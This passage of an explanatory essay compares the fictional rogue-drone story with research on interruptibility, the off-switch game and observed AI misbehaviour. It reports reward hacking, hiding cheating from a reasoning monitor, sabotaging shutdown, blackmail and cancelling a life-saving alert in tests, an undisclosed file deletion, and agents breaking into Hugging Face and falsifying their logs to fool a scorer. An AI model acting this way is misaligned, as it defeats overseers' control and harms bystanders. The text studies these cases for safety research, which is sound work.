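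Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it learns to do in the long run, so that it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both estimate how much reward each action will lead to. After every step, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced that action.

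Suppose a drone flies towards a site where its best next action is a strike worth 10 points, but in four approaches out of ten the operator takes over and turns it away, so it scores nothing. Ignoring any discount for delay, Q-learning assigns the approach a value of 10, because it counts the strike the drone could have made even when the operator prevented it. Sarsa assigns it a value of 6, the average of what happened. An action that stopped the operator from taking over would therefore add 4 points per approach under Sarsa, and the drone could learn to take it, but it would add nothing under Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but that a small change fixes Sarsa. In the changed version, when a person interrupts, the update uses an action the agent would have chosen itself.

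This result doesn't cover every drone. It requires the interruption to work by overriding the agent's action. If a refusal is an ordinary event in the drone's environment, like bad weather or a jammed missile, Q-learning will take the lost points into account too. The proof also assumes that the agent explores forever and faces a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other. A simulator can meet that last condition by restarting with a living operator, but the real world can't be reset after an operator is killed. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms can be fixed so easily, such as those that search directly for a good policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes policy gradient, one such method, as not safely interruptible without changes, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

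"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that even an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

### When an agent gains by leaving the human in charge

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to ignore interruptions, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which it would have an incentive to allow them. In their off-switch game, a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human is considering an action. The action's value to the human is U, which the human knows and the robot does not. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

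A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting gives the robot the larger of U and 0 in every case. Without waiting, it has to choose on the basis of its average estimate. Writing E for that average, the result is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

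Suppose a drone estimates that a strike has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its operator and a 20% chance of being a mistake worth −30. Firing at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the operator's decision is worth 8 on average, because the operator allows the good strikes and stops the bad ones. This drone would do worse by killing its operator, because the operator can tell which strikes are mistakes and the drone can't.

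The drone in Hamilton's story, by contrast, is certain that each site is worth 10 points, so a refusal gives it no information and only loses it points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's preferences does best to wait for the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. By the drone's score, an operator who forbids four good targets out of ten makes four mistakes and so isn't perfectly rational.

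Real operators make mistakes, so the case for waiting depends on how sure the drone is. If the operator in the example gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which beats firing at once as long as the operator is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the drone is instead 99% sure that the strike is good, firing at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so waiting is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but find the same trade-off. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child a big red off switch. Designers also cannot simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is not much use.

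*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the original analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The original game assumes that asking the human has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the human knows everything the robot knows.

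Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the last of these assumptions and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human may do better by sometimes bypassing the human. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, but only the human knows which version the computer runs. New code crashes the old version, while old code does little harm on the new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human has to answer without knowing which code it has, and the pair earn 1 point on average. If it asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, they average 1.75. A drone whose sensors showed it things its operator couldn't see might have a similar reason to fire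 without asking, even if it had the same goal as its operator.

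## What AI systems have been seen to do

In Hamilton's story, the drone earns points in a way its designers did not intend, finds another way when they penalise the first, and attacks the person and the equipment that control it. An AI system could do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

The older cases involve programs that play video games and have only the information the game gives them, which is roughly how Hamilton's audience would have imagined the drone. Most recent cases involve language-model agents. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, and an agent is such a model connected to tools that let it run commands and work through long tasks alone. An agent of this kind can plan, whereas a drone trained from scratch on points would have to find a strategy mostly by luck.

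### Earning points in an unintended way

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained with reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

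The boat is one agent in one game, but it learned in much the way the drone would have. It also damaged things around it, presumably because the damage lowered its score by less than the targets raised it. But no person was supervising the boat or withholding points, so it had no one to turn against.

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy wrote the Tetris program that Paul Scharre mentioned. It took a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game, picked out the numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would make them rise further. It played Tetris badly, and when the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused. The program planned ahead by trying out button presses and did not learn from reward, so its method was less like the drone's than the boat's was. Its behaviour was a little more like the drone's, because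 it stopped the process that was about to make it lose. It didn't need to understand the game to do this, because pause was one of the buttons it could press.

Language-model agents now do similar things in office and programming work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

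In one of the runs, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This resembles the drone story in that the agent harmed its own side while carrying out its assigned task. But the other team was not supervising the agent, and the agent gained nothing from the harm itself.

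The figures are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that they usually rely on human inspection or on language models as judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

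Cheating rates also depend on the task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. So Cory Doctorow was right to count reward hacking among AI's real faults, even while dismissing Hamilton's story. But a rate of 0.8% suggests that training on a score doesn't have to produce a system that cheats often.

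### Finding another route after a penalty

There is less evidence for the drone's second step, the switch from attacking the operator to attacking the tower. The closest experiment is probably one that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. They were training a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They had a second model read this reasoning, and they subtracted reward when the second model found a plan to cheat. This helped under light training, but under heavier training the first model kept cheating and stopped writing down that it meant to.

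The logic is the same as with the communication tower. The penalty applied only to the written plan, and cheating still earned reward, so training favoured whatever kept the reward and avoided the penalty. Unlike the drone in the story, the model hid its old method rather than looking for a new target. The experiment also doesn't show that penalties always fail. A penalty that reliably caught the cheating itself, not just the plan, would have made cheating much less rewarding.

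Faisal cites research published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that holds generally, a badly chosen score that rewards cheating could make a system more likely to act against its overseers, even where doing so earns no points.

### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, tested in 2025 whether language models would let themselves be switched off. Each model had to solve a series of basic maths problems. After the third, a warning appeared that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The instructions had told the model to allow this. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that, in the first results, OpenAI's codex-mini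 sabotaged the shutdown program in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time they were instructed to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the models had received conflicting orders. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and it was unclear which took priority. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, the models stopped resisting. In their view, the models were trying to follow confusing instructions and had no wish to survive.

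Palisade answered that clearer wording reduces the behaviour but does not always end it. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly firm prompts, ending with the instruction that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed. In the later journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) reported that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. They were surprised to find that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use for standing instructions.

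Both sides seem partly right. The results vary so much with wording that ambiguity must explain some of the resistance, but it doesn't explain well why a model would interfere almost every time after an explicit order not to. Even that doesn't show a desire to survive. A reader who commented on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that the models behave as if they were still in training and put satisfying an imagined grader, who will score them at the end, above following the instructions. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the experiment resembles Hamilton's story, in which the drone resists control because control lowers its score.

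The shutdown program also resembles the communication tower more than the operator, since people could use it to stop the system. Disabling it meant interfering with software on the machine where the model was already working. No person was in danger, and nobody had trained the models on this task by giving them points for disabling the program.

### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, contains the experiment that most resembles the operator's death in the drone story. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at a fictional company. Each model read messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and, in some versions, that the company's aims now conflicted with its assigned goal. In the best-known scenario, the model could blackmail the executive over an affair. In a more extreme one, the executive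 was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert would have brought help, but the model could cancel it, and most of the models tested were willing to do so.

The obvious objection is that the setup was contrived. The researchers gave the model a threat, a motive and an opportunity, and left it few other ways to protect its goal. The model might also have recognised the situation as a story and supplied the usual ending. Anthropic conceded much of this, called the server-room scenario extremely contrived, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use of its models. It had a partial answer to the suspicion that the models were playing along. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. One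 would expect the opposite pattern from a model that misbehaved because it had spotted the fiction, though a model's written remarks are an uncertain guide to what drives its behaviour.

This is better evidence than Hamilton's thought experiment because the models chose what to do. It is still weak evidence of how often an AI system would let someone die outside such a test. As in the drone story, the person who dies had made a decision that stood in the system's way. But the models worked out from the emails what cancelling the alert would achieve. They received no points for the death and had not learned to cause it over thousands of attempts.

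### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No researcher had scripted the attack, and the target was a real company. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days.

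The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Within about four hours they had a general method for producing the flags without doing the tasks.

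The agents concluded from the paper describing the test that the automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI had not actually switched on this check, but because the agents expected it, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it instead of simply handing in their flags. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, hoping to find records showing how the scorer worked.

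OpenAI initially said on 21 July that the models had wanted the test's solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. But in a summary of the August investigation's findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the reason agents gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also looked for solutions to particular tasks or for login details that the group could use.

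This is the nearest real event to the second step of Hamilton's story. The agents had a way to earn the score, expected a penalty for using it, and looked for a way around the penalty. However, they only inferred that penalty, whereas the drone's trainers imposed one. A similar-looking episode from the same month is weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had removed an earlier message board by 6 July and repaired the flaw that agents were exploiting, and that two days later agents had built another by a completely different mechanism. OpenAI had blocked a route rather than penalised its use in training, and the agents may not have been reacting to the repair. According to METR, the agent that started the main board was asking for help with an impossible task.

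The comparison with killing the operator is looser. Like the drone's operator, the scorer stood between the agents and success, and they tried to deceive or corrupt it. But the scorer was software, and Hugging Face, which the agents attacked for information, was a bystander with no authority over them. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% had managed to falsify small parts of them. The tampering was almost always aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

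Other details do not fit a points-driven drone well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest, which a system would not do if it was maximising only its own score. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused, reasoning that the activity was malicious. The drone in Hamilton's story had no comparable knowledge of right and wrong.

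The investigation's limits affect how much we can conclude from it. OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the investigators couldn't confirm that the agents learned to act this way by being rewarded for it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was cut without a note. The investigators could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for roughly 95% of the activity, and they relied on another OpenAI model to read most of the records. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected to the narrow scope, and one argued that a report OpenAI could redact should not be called independent. These complaints are fair, but they cast little doubt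 on the break-in itself, which both OpenAI and Hugging Face acknowledged.

Agents have exceeded their instructions at other times too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, and 25 of those also involved some form of deception.

None of the systems described above was a weapon, and none was a military system that attacked its own operator to raise a score. Armed forces have little reason to publicise such a failure, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that it has never happened, but the drone story is not evidence that it has.
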